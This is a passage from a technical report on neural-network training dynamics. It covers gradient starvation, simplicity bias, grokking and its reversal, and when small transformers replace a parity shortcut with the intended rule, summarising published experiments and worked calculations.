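The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is 0.5 when an example's margin $m$ is zero, about 0.0067 when it is 5 and about 0.000045 when it is 10. It scales the example's contribution to the update of every parameter, including those that could detect the complex feature. Once the simple feature has produced a large margin, the example has almost no further effect on the network.

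A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Take two features that both always match the label, and give each its own pair of weights, as in the linear network of the previous section. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their contributions to the margin, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the strengths of their signals. If each pair of weights starts balanced,

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \frac{2k_i\,c_i}{1+e^{c_1+c_2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c_2(t)}{c_2(0)} = \left(\frac{c_1(t)}{c_1(0)}\right)^{k_2/k_1}$$

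Suppose the strengths are 3 and 1, and both contributions start at 0.000001. On its own, the slow feature would bring the margin to 5 by about $t = 34$. With both features present, the fast one brings it to 5 by $t = 11.5$, when the slow one contributes only 0.00017. The margin reaches 10 at about $t = 420$, when the slow feature's contribution is still only 0.00022. The slow feature's contribution would not reach 1 until the fast feature's contribution reached a trillion.

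The earlier network eventually learned the weak pattern too, because learning the strong pattern did not correct the weak pattern's errors. Here both features correct the same errors, so whichever grows first removes the errors that would have made the other grow. The order of learning therefore determines which feature the network ends up using.

Researchers call this gradient starvation. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) mention an earlier proposal that gradient starvation causes simplicity bias in networks whose weights barely change during training. They find the proposal's conditions hard to interpret.

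Gradient starvation makes the gradient small but not zero, so a network can seem to have converged when it has not. Other influences on the weights, such as a bias toward small weight norm, may then matter more, and some transformers eventually stop using a shortcut. The stopping rule used by Shah and colleagues leaves open the possibility of such a late change, because a loss of 0.01 would correspond to a margin of only about 4.6 if every example had the same margin.

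### Training for longer

Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a network for longer on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. The network was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained for 256 epochs from unusually small starting weights. At intervals, they trained a separate linear classifier to identify the photograph's class from the network's last-layer features. For this test, they paired digits and photographs at random, so the digits gave no information about the photographs.

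This linear classifier's accuracy rose quickly early in training but peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% when the same training method was applied to the photographs alone. Digits could still be read from the last layer with about 99% accuracy. More training did not restore the missing information about the photographs. With a small penalty on the linear classifier's weights, its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256.

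Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the linear classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. Some information about the photographs had therefore survived, but in features that were tiny compared with those for the digits. This test measures what someone could extract from the network, not what the network used to make its decisions, so it gives less direct support than the shuffling test for the idea that longer training left the complex feature undeveloped.

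Tsoy and Konstantinov encountered the vanishing gradient when they simulated a four-neuron network to check an assumption in their theory. Late in training, the gradients shrank so much that learning almost stopped. The researchers compensated by raising the learning rate exponentially. The sizes of the four neurons initially differed by a factor of up to 1,000 but eventually became almost equal. At a constant learning rate, someone watching the run could easily have mistaken the slowdown for convergence.

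Morwani and colleagues go further and describe the limit of training itself, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and logistic loss. Earlier theory shows that if training such a network converges, it converges to the solution with the largest margin for a given weight norm. They prove that when one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut and a wide enough gap, and the others need several cuts, this solution uses only the single-cut coordinate. The proof requires the coordinates to be independent within each class, plus some technical conditions.

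This theoretical result directly supports the endpoint claim because it does not depend on which feature the network learned first. It is compatible with Shah and colleagues' argument that relying on the simple feature gives a small margin, because the two groups measure margin differently. Shah and colleagues measure the distance from the data to the decision boundary, which would be larger if the network used all the features. Morwani and colleagues measure the network's scores relative to the size of its weights.

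They also found a similar narrowing with real photographs. A small network trained on features from a frozen image classifier sorted photographs into two classes with 93.1% accuracy. Shuffling everything except one direction in those features lowered accuracy only to 89.9%, while shuffling that one direction lowered it to 49.5%. The effective number of directions in the network's first layer dropped sharply towards the end of training, so a network's final simplicity can develop late rather than persist from its first steps.

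### Simplicity that training cannot leave

A network can also get stuck at a simple solution while it still makes errors on most of its training data. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) traces this to starting a ReLU network from very small weights.

At first, the network's output is close to zero, so its neurons hardly affect one another's training. Each neuron turns towards or away from an average of the inputs that activate it, weighted by their labels. Because its weights are tiny, a small change in them can turn the neuron completely, long before it is large enough to affect the output. The neurons start out pointing in every direction, but by the end of this phase, called early alignment, nearly all of them point in one of a few directions.

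In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2025), Boursier and Flammarion follow this process to the end of training in a regression problem, where the network predicts a number. The labels are a linear function of the input plus random noise, $y_k = \beta^\top x_k + \eta_k$. A wide enough network could fit every noisy label. But with enough examples, early alignment leaves only two groups of neurons, pointing in nearly opposite directions. One group is active on the examples where $\beta^\top x_k$ is positive (the set $S_+$), and the other on the rest.

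Each group then behaves like a single neuron and grows until it reaches the least-squares solution for its half of the data, the linear function with the smallest total squared error. For the first group, with solution $\beta_+$, this means that

$$\sum_{k \in S_+} \big(y_k - \beta_+^\top x_k\big)\,x_k = 0$$

The left side is also, up to a constant factor, the push that training gives to every neuron in the group. The individual errors are not zero, but their effects cancel. To fit the noise, some neurons would have to respond to different subsets of the examples, so that the errors no longer cancelled. But after early alignment, all the neurons in the group respond to the same examples, so none is pushed to change.

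Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network ends at this nearly linear solution if the number of examples $n$ is at least of order $d^3 \log d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The result holds with high probability for any wide network, even one with far more neurons than examples. The proof requires a symmetric input distribution with a gap around the boundary between the two halves, and starting weights of a particular form.

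Their experiments dropped the gap and the special starting weights. They trained networks of 10,000 neurons on five-dimensional inputs for 8 million SGD steps. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the networks fitted the noise and did much worse on new data than least squares. With more, they mostly stopped fitting the noise and ended close to the least-squares solution, although a few stray neurons still fitted some of the noise. The share of neurons closely aligned with that solution rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

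Boursier and Flammarion tested whether overly large steps were keeping the network from settling at a better solution by continuing one run for 4 million more steps while reducing the learning rate almost to zero. The training loss stayed near 0.082, slightly below the noise variance of 0.09. They found similar behaviour with the Adam optimiser and with GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. With ten-dimensional inputs, however, the networks stopped fitting all the noise at around 10,000 examples and came close to the least-squares solution only at around 80,000.

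This kind of lasting simplicity is not evidence for the endpoint claim, because the network never reaches the complex solutions, which fit the training data better. Gradient starvation slows learning because the errors have almost disappeared, whereas early alignment can stop learning while substantial errors remain. The failure is useful in this example because fitting the noise would make predictions on new data worse, but it would be harmful if the unfitted part were a real pattern.

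### Order and reliance in one ImageNet model

All these experiments either used artificial data or tested a small network on top of a trained one. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured both the order in which a standard image classifier learns features and how much it relies on simple ones at the end of training. They trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, reaching 78.9% validation accuracy. They then extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, each a direction in the layer's activity that responds to something in the image.

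Their measure of complexity is how much of the network's computation a feature requires. For a feature $z$,

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell(z)$$

where $n$ is the number of layers and $I_\ell(z)$ is how well a linear readout can recover the feature from layer $\ell$. A feature that is available from the first layers scores near 0, and one that appears only at the end scores near 1. Simple features included sky, grass and straight lines, while the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

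Fel and colleagues measured the order in which features were learned by checking how well a linear readout could recover each final feature from the second-to-last layer at earlier epochs. More complex features tended to become available later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. This supports the claim that simpler features are learned first, though only as a tendency. The method starts from the features of the finished network, so it would miss a simple feature that the network learned early and later discarded.

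A feature's importance was measured as its average contribution to the network's score for a class. After the first epoch, important features were not especially simple. By epoch 90, simple features were clearly more important on average than complex ones, so the network's reliance on simple features developed during training.

Fel and colleagues also extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. Average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but it fell among the most important 1% of features. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. Their measure depends on where in the network a feature is available, so a feature can score as simpler without any change in what it detects. They also warn that the measure may overstate complexity early in training, when the layers are not yet well organised. Because they extracted new features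 each time, the fall in complexity could partly reflect simpler features replacing complex ones in the top 1%.

The study covers one network and does not compare alternative solutions that fit the data equally well, so it cannot settle whether networks prefer simple solutions at the end of training. Unlike the networks Shah and colleagues studied, this one did not depend only on simple features. Most of the complex features contributed little individually, but the network's performance dropped noticeably when Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex ones.

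## Why can a network change its solution after it already fits the training data?

Once a network fits its training examples, the gradients from those examples shrink, which helps an early solution persist. But some networks still change from one solution that fits every example to another, sometimes after a thousand times as much training as it took to reach the first. The best-known case is grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fit the training data.

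### Arithmetic with remainders

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the effect in small transformers that learned to fill in arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13, and dividing by a number undoes multiplying by it. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. It trained on a random half of that table's 9,312 entries.

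The network reached close to perfect training accuracy in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half of the table barely rose above chance until about step 100,000, and was nearly perfect only at about step 1,000,000. Its loss on these unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so the network seemed to be getting worse.

Memorising the entries and learning the rule both fit the training half perfectly, so errors on the training data cannot explain this change of solution. The unseen entries serve as a conflict test, because a network that has only memorised its half of the table can only guess at them.

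The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. When Power and colleagues trained a network on 25–30% of the entries in another table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% of the entries raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with some of the explanations below.

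### Inside a network that grokked

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

The trained network treats numbers as angles. It represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so adding 113 to a number turns it through a whole number of circles and changes nothing. It combines these values through the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

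$$\sum_{k} \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every term equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network used five frequencies $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

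They knew the algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training data with those frequencies removed. They used the results to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies | High |
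| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric algorithm grows, and training performance depends on it more and more | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised part disappears | Falls suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that performs one identifiable computation. The general circuit, which performs the trigonometric algorithm, had formed well before test accuracy rose. The memorising circuit was still adding wrong scores on unseen pairs, and test accuracy jumped only when this interference disappeared. The weight norm fell smoothly while the general circuit formed and sharply while the memorising circuit was removed, which suggested that weight decay was driving both processes.

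A test of behaviour alone would therefore have dated the change thousands of epochs too late. Researchers could date it earlier by looking inside the network, but only because they already knew the algorithm it had learned by the end of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that researchers typically derive their internal measures from the network at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

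### Why memorising costs more

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network switches from a circuit that only fits the training data to one that also generalises because the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it gives the right answer the same score with a smaller weight norm. Their explanation requires that both circuits fit the training data but only one generalises, that the general circuit is more efficient, and that it is slower to learn.

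After the network fits the training data, larger scores for the correct answers still reduce the loss, but weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. When these two effects balance, the network can still lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

Adding weight decay to the two-feature calculation in the previous section shows how this works. Each feature's contribution to the margin, $c_i$, now follows

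$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = 2c_i\left(\frac{k_i}{1+e^{c_1+c_2}} - \lambda\right)$$

A contribution of $c_i$ uses a squared weight norm of $2c_i/k_i$, so a feature with a larger $k_i$ is more efficient. In this example, the first feature stands for memorising, with $k_1 = 1$ and a starting value of 0.1. The second stands for the general rule, with $k_2 = 2$ but a starting value of $10^{-8}$. We set $\lambda$ to 0.001.

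Memorising brings the margin to 5 by about $t = 24$, when the general rule contributes only 0.00003. The margin then settles near 6.9, where the push from the data balances the decay of the memorising weights. The same push is twice as strong for the general rule, so its contribution keeps growing slowly, at a rate of $2\lambda$, and overtakes that of memorising at about $t = 6{,}300$. In the end, the general rule alone gives a margin of 7.6 with just over half the squared weight norm that memorising used.

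Halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait, to about $t = 12{,}400$. Without weight decay, the general rule would overtake only once each contribution reached a million, and the gradient would vanish long before that. Weight decay avoids this gradient starvation by stopping the margin from growing, so the examples keep contributing some gradient.

Weight decay would have shrunk the slow feature in the previous section to nothing, because that feature had a weaker signal and was less efficient as well as slower to learn. This may be why penalising weight norm did not help Shah and colleagues' networks use their complex feature.

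Varma and colleagues tested their three conditions in a similar simulation. Test loss fell late when all three held. It never fell when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it fell without delay when they made both circuits equally quick to learn. They do not explain why general circuits are slower to learn in real networks.

### Reversing the change

The account also predicts that a network will prefer memorising below the critical dataset size, at which a memorising circuit and a general circuit are equally efficient. A memorising circuit must store another answer for each added training example, whereas a general circuit needs no extra weights. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows.

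To check this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same score, while the others did not. But efficiency varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks did better than those using the trigonometric algorithm.

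The theory also predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 until the networks learned the rule, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On small enough subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With around 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at about 70% accuracy on the remaining pairs. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which accuracy dropped. The theory predicts this, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient.

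The experimenters added no new examples, so this differs from the common case in which a network forgets an old task while training on a new one. The rule also fitted every remaining example, so the network did not lose it because of training errors. Ungrokking is therefore strong evidence that training can prefer one perfect fit to another, and that the preferred fit need not be the rule that generalises.

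Varma and colleagues expected that a network trained on close to the critical number of pairs might end with a mixture of both circuits, an outcome they call semi-grokking. Their theory allowed this but did not require it. They trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one with 83% test accuracy.

In other runs, accuracy stalled at a middling level only temporarily. A network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100%.

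The critical size also depends on the weights a network starts with. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, roughly twice as many as the networks that had already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. In related runs, networks that began with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that began with random weights, so at least some of the randomly initialized networks had not found the best solution available.

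### When the switch happens

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin et al., 2023) proves that certain networks must switch solutions late in training if they start with large weights and have a little weight decay. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for a fixed $L$, so $f_{c\theta}(x) = c^L f_\theta(x)$. Training starts from $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\alpha$ is a large number and $\bar\theta$ is a fixed set of weights that gives an output of zero.

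At first, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes, so $\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta$. If $\delta(t)$ is the small change in direction, then

$$f_{\theta(t)}(x) \approx \left(\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\right)^L \big\langle \nabla f_{\bar\theta}(x),\, \delta(t) \big\rangle$$

While the factor in front is huge, a tiny $\delta$ is enough to fit all the labels. The gradient $\nabla f_{\bar\theta}(x)$ depends only on the starting weights, so the network behaves like a linear model whose features never change. Researchers call this a kernel solution. It lasts until the factor is no longer large, at about

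$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha$$

After that, the network can keep fitting the data only by changing direction, and so by learning new features. Lyu and colleagues prove that it soon approaches a solution to the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

After the network fits the training data, further training pushes it toward the smallest weight norm that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. The proof shows that the network meets the standard conditions for a minimum, but those conditions don't guarantee that its norm is the smallest possible.

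With a starting scale of $\alpha = 100$ and weight decay of $\lambda = 0.001$, the switch comes at about $t = 4{,}600$. Halving the weight decay would double that time, and so would raising the starting scale to 10,000. For very large $\alpha$, the switch is short compared with the wait before it. In experiments on addition modulo 97 with a two-layer ReLU network, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump in test accuracy, as the theory suggests.

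In a table-filling example, Lyu and colleagues gave a model 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table. The early solution reproduces those entries and puts zero everywhere else. The late solution has a small weight norm. A small norm favours tables built from few patterns, and a multiplication table can be built from just one. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the others fell sharply only after about a million steps.

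Their theory also predicts when the switch should do harm. A diagonal linear network predicts from $\sum_k w_k x_k$, where $w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2$. The smallest squared weight norm that can produce a given $w_k$ is $|w_k|$, reached when either $u_k$ or $v_k$ is zero. The late solution therefore keeps the sum of the $|w_k|$ small, which favours using few inputs, whereas the early solution keeps the sum of the $w_k^2$ small, which favours spreading the coefficients over many inputs.

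When only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the network fitted its 256 examples early and reached 100% test accuracy much later. Lyu and colleagues then generated data in which the true rule used many inputs and a wide gap separated the classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, and with more training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this misgrokking. (Some transformers also lose a general ability late in training, when they stop learning from the examples in their prompts.)

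Both of these networks moved from an evenly spread solution to a sparse one. Whether this improved test accuracy depended on the rule behind the data, so even when test accuracy rises late in training, the training process is not optimizing for it.

### Moving along the perfect fits

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes the path a network takes after it has memorised the data. Its smallest example is a model $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ that learns addition from the single fact that 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit this fact. Starting from weights of $(-1, 1)$, the model reaches about $(0, 2)$ within 10 steps, where it ignores the first number and doubles the second. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to about $(1, 1)$, where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

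The same process removed the needless part of $w$ in the regression model at the start of the report. Musat proves that a version of it occurs in smooth networks trained with squared error, in the limit of very weak weight decay. The solutions with zero loss generally form a curved surface in the space of all weights. Near this surface, the loss falls fastest in a direction almost straight towards it, so the loss keeps the network close to the surface without moving it along the surface. Weight decay then moves the network along the surface in whichever direction reduces the weight norm fastest.

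In small networks learning modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction most closely during the jump in test accuracy. Musat also simulated the first layer of a network, assuming that the second layer always fitted the training data perfectly. Training loss was therefore zero throughout, but test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000.

The result does not cover the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use. A small norm also does not guarantee the right rule. If the true rule behind 1 + 1 = 2 had been to double the second number, the model would have been right at $(0, 2)$ and then moved away from that solution.

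### Learned first but not simplest

In modular addition, networks first learn a solution with a larger weight norm and end at one with a smaller norm. If a smaller norm means a simpler solution, then the simpler solution is preferred at the end of training but not learned first. The same is true if simplicity means a shorter description, because listing the answers to the roughly 3,830 training pairs used by Nanda and colleagues takes about 26,000 bits, whereas the rule fits on one line.

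This only seems to conflict with the image and language models that learned simple statistics first, because those models had simple statistics to learn. In the full table for modular addition, every answer remains equally likely when only one of the two numbers is known. A network therefore cannot do better than chance by using a single number, whereas an image classifier can by using average colours.

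The evidence for the endpoint claim is narrow because most of these experiments included a penalty on weight norm in the training objective. The two solutions fitted the data equally well, but the penalty favoured one of them. The runs without weight decay show whether training has the same preference without that penalty.

### Grokking without weight decay

An earlier account attributes the change to the weight norm itself. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that training loss is low at any large enough norm, while test loss is low only within a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data at once but generalise only after its norm shrinks into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. But Lyu and colleagues object that in many networks, multiplying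 all the weights by a positive constant leaves every classification unchanged. Such a network can represent the same classifiers at any norm, so the norm alone cannot explain why some of those classifiers generalise.

Another explanation is a transition from lazy to rich training. The network first fits the data with almost no change in its features, as in the kernel phase above, and then learns new features. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary of this work, the delay depends on the scale of the output and on how well the initial features suit the task. The transition explains why shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without weight decay, but not why deeper networks, or those trained with the usual logarithmic loss, so often seem to need it. Nanda and colleagues' networks, for example, never generalised without weight decay or a similar penalty.

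In theory, the logarithmic loss favours a large margin for a given weight norm even without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that a two-layer network eventually generalised this way, but very slowly. Even though they kept raising the learning rate as the loss fell, test accuracy climbed from about 0 to 100% between times of roughly $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$. This effect alone can't explain the original run by Power and colleagues, which took a million steps. That run used the Adam optimiser on random batches, and batch noise is one of several other influences that can favour general solutions. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete here, and suggest that some such influence adds to the effect of weight decay.

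Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found another obstacle, rounding error. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which sums the exponentials of all the scores. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it at 1. Once the right answer's score is roughly 16 above the others, their exponentials are too small relative to its own to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that would strengthen the right answer disappears. Learning stops even though the true gradient is not zero.

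When Prieto and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay, generalisation stopped when these numerical errors began. Using 64-bit arithmetic delayed both the errors and the point at which generalisation stopped. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. With this change, networks grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay, in settings where they had previously stayed at chance. Their weight norm rose substantially as they grokked.

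Grokking therefore does not require the weight norm to fall. This is compatible with a preference for a large margin relative to the norm, since the margin and the norm can grow together. Prieto and colleagues changed the loss function, so their result does not show that the usual loss would have led to the same solution with exact arithmetic.

They also explain the delay differently from Varma and colleagues. After a network fits the data, most of each update only makes its existing scores larger, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. When they removed that part of each update, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without memorising first. They think weight decay works mainly by counteracting this growth and the rounding errors that follow.

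Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that has no circuits. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs, which give a model more ways to fit the training data without the rule. Prieto and colleagues instead made memorising harder. Each number is usually coded as a list of 113 digits with a single 1, but they used a random string of 14 binary digits. Training and test accuracy then rose together, although the rule was still addition modulo 113.

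## When does training replace a shortcut with the intended rule?

Networks that grok start by memorising answers that fit every training example. Most shortcuts, by contrast, give the wrong answer on some training examples, and these exceptions push training towards the intended rule. The exceptions are not always enough to replace the shortcut. For example, Shah and colleagues' networks memorised them and went on using the simple coordinate.

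### The parity of a sum

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers on a task where some runs end with the model using the intended rule and others with it using a shortcut. Each example is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity of their sum (whether the sum is odd or even). The shortcut is the parity of the largest number. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 2, the sum is 32 and the largest number is 14, so the shortcut gives the right answer. If the 2 were a 1, the sum would be 31 and the shortcut would fail.

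The training sets held 16,384 sequences, and the shortcut was right in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. At 50%, it is no better than chance. At 90%, it still fails on about 1,640 sequences, so a model that switches to the rule is abandoning a solution that doesn't fit all the training data. Like the earlier switch from colour to shape, this switch does not test the endpoint claim.

The conflict test used 2,048 new sequences on which the shortcut is always wrong. A model scores near 0% if it follows the shortcut, about 50% if it guesses, and 100% if it has learned the rule. Memorising the training set hardly helps, because there are 3.2 million possible sequences. Chou and Hoang ran each setup from 30 random seeds for 15,000 epochs and checked the models every 100 epochs. They counted a run as a success if the model got all 2,048 sequences right at any check, even if it later got worse.

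| Model | Shortcut right in 50% | Shortcut right in 70% | Shortcut right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

In two-layer models, a more reliable shortcut made the model more likely to find the rule. This is surprising because a common remedy for shortcuts is to remove examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label, which is the 50% setting. Chou and Hoang did not test any of the standard remedies. The failures at 50% also differed in kind from those at 90%, because at 50% the models had no useful shortcut to keep and never found the rule.

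Two-layer models behaved the same way when the shortcut was the parity of the first number instead of the largest. With two heads, the number of successful runs out of 30 rose from 0 to 20 to 23 as the shortcut became more reliable. One-layer models did best on that task when the shortcut was 70% reliable and almost always failed when it was 90% reliable.

### From shortcut to rule inside the model

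Within the first 100 epochs at 90%, every architecture became almost perfectly accurate on sequences that fit the shortcut, while its accuracy on the conflict test fell towards zero. No seed of the one-layer, one-head models ever scored above 3% on that test. In the successful two-layer models, conflict accuracy began to rise after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, while accuracy on the other sequences stayed close to perfect. If training had stopped at epoch 1,000, many of these models would have looked permanently stuck on the shortcut.

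An attention head that carries out the shortcut gives more weight to larger numbers. Chou and Hoang measured this by the rank correlation between a head's attention scores and the numbers' sizes, where 1 means perfect agreement. When the shortcut was right in 70% or 90% of the training data, this correlation peaked between 0.95 and 0.99, whether or not the model later learned the rule. So the shortcut circuit's peak strength does not predict whether training will replace it.

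The models differed later in training. At 90%, the correlation was still 0.97 at the end of training in one-layer, one-head models, but had dropped to 0.68 on average in two-layer, two-head models. Among the two-layer models, the successful ones ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number in a test sequence, and the unsuccessful ones with 62%.

Some models made progress towards the rule without reaching it. All 30 two-layer, two-head models developed at least one head that helped on both kinds of sequence, by about epoch 960 on average, but seven never passed the conflict test. Those seven may have memorised their exceptions, but tests on new sequences cannot show this.

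### Do the exceptions push harder?

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut's success leads to its replacement. Once the model confidently gets the 90% of examples that fit the shortcut right, their gradients nearly vanish, while the exceptions are still wrong and still produce large gradients. They argue that in a model with a spare layer, these gradients can build a circuit for the rule. When the shortcut fits only 50% of examples, the model doesn't learn it, so the exceptions never produce larger gradients than the rest.

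To check this, they compared the gradients from the two groups of examples at the end of training. In the two-layer, two-head models at 90%, the average gradient from exceptions was 16.8 times as large as the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut. But in the one-layer, one-head models, which never stopped using the shortcut, the exceptions' average gradient was still 8.8 times as large.

Some arithmetic shows why the second figure is so high. Let $r$ be the share of the training data that fits the shortcut, and let $g_{\text{fit}}$ and $g_{\text{exc}}$ be the average gradients from the two groups. If training has settled, and weight decay is small enough to ignore, the total gradient is zero:

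$$r\,g_{\text{fit}} + (1-r)\,g_{\text{exc}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\|g_{\text{exc}}\|}{\|g_{\text{fit}}\|} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

This gives ratios of 1, 2.3 and 9 for the three training sets. The one-layer, one-head models had ratios of 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8. At 90%, the gradients from the two groups also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. So a ratio of about nine is what we should see in a model that has stopped changing. Each exception's gradient is nine times as large, but nine times as many examples have gradients in the opposite direction.

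Chou and Hoang treat a ratio of nine as a minimum and point out that the two-layer models exceed it. However, the ratios in those models varied widely between seeds, and Chou and Hoang suggest that the change of circuit may itself have reduced the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut. If so, part of the high ratio is an effect of learning the rule rather than a cause. They describe all of this evidence as correlational.

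The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the mechanism. Suppose a small part of the model already computes the rule. Every example then pushes that part to grow, whether it fits the shortcut or not. When the shortcut has the confidence that minimises its loss, the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ from the logistic loss is $1-r$ for examples that fit and $r$ for exceptions. The average push towards the rule is therefore

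$$r(1-r) + (1-r)r = 2r(1-r)$$

This is 0.5 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.18 at $r = 0.9$. At $r = 0.9$, the exceptions supply half of the push despite being a tenth of the data, but the total push is smaller. By this calculation, a reliable shortcut should slow the learning of the rule. That matches the results for the one-layer, one-head models, but the opposite happened with two layers.

Vanishing gradients also do not explain the results well on one of the three-class tasks, where the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 and the shortcut is the remainder of the first number. When the shortcut was right in half of the training data, 27 of 30 two-layer, two-head models learned the rule, compared with none when it was right 33% of the time, which is chance. But a model that relies on a shortcut with 50% accuracy does best by giving the shortcut's answer 50% probability, so even the examples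 it gets right keep a substantial gradient. When the shortcut was right only 15% of the time, 28 of 30 models learned the rule. Such a shortcut is still informative, because the answer it gives is unlikely to be correct.

### A shortcut that contains part of the rule

Another explanation, that learning the shortcut teaches the model part of the rule, fits the measurements at least as well. A model must represent whether a number is odd or even both to use the parity of the largest number and to find the parity of the sum. With balanced data, no single number predicts the label, so learning parity one number at a time does not lower the loss.

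Chou and Hoang measured how well the information a head passes on separates odd numbers from even ones, with a maximum possible score of 0.867. In two-layer, two-head models at 90%, the score was already 0.80 when the shortcut circuit was at its strongest, compared with 0.29 in the same models trained on balanced data. One-layer, one-head models at 90% reached 0.74 and still failed, so separating odd from even numbers is not sufficient on its own.

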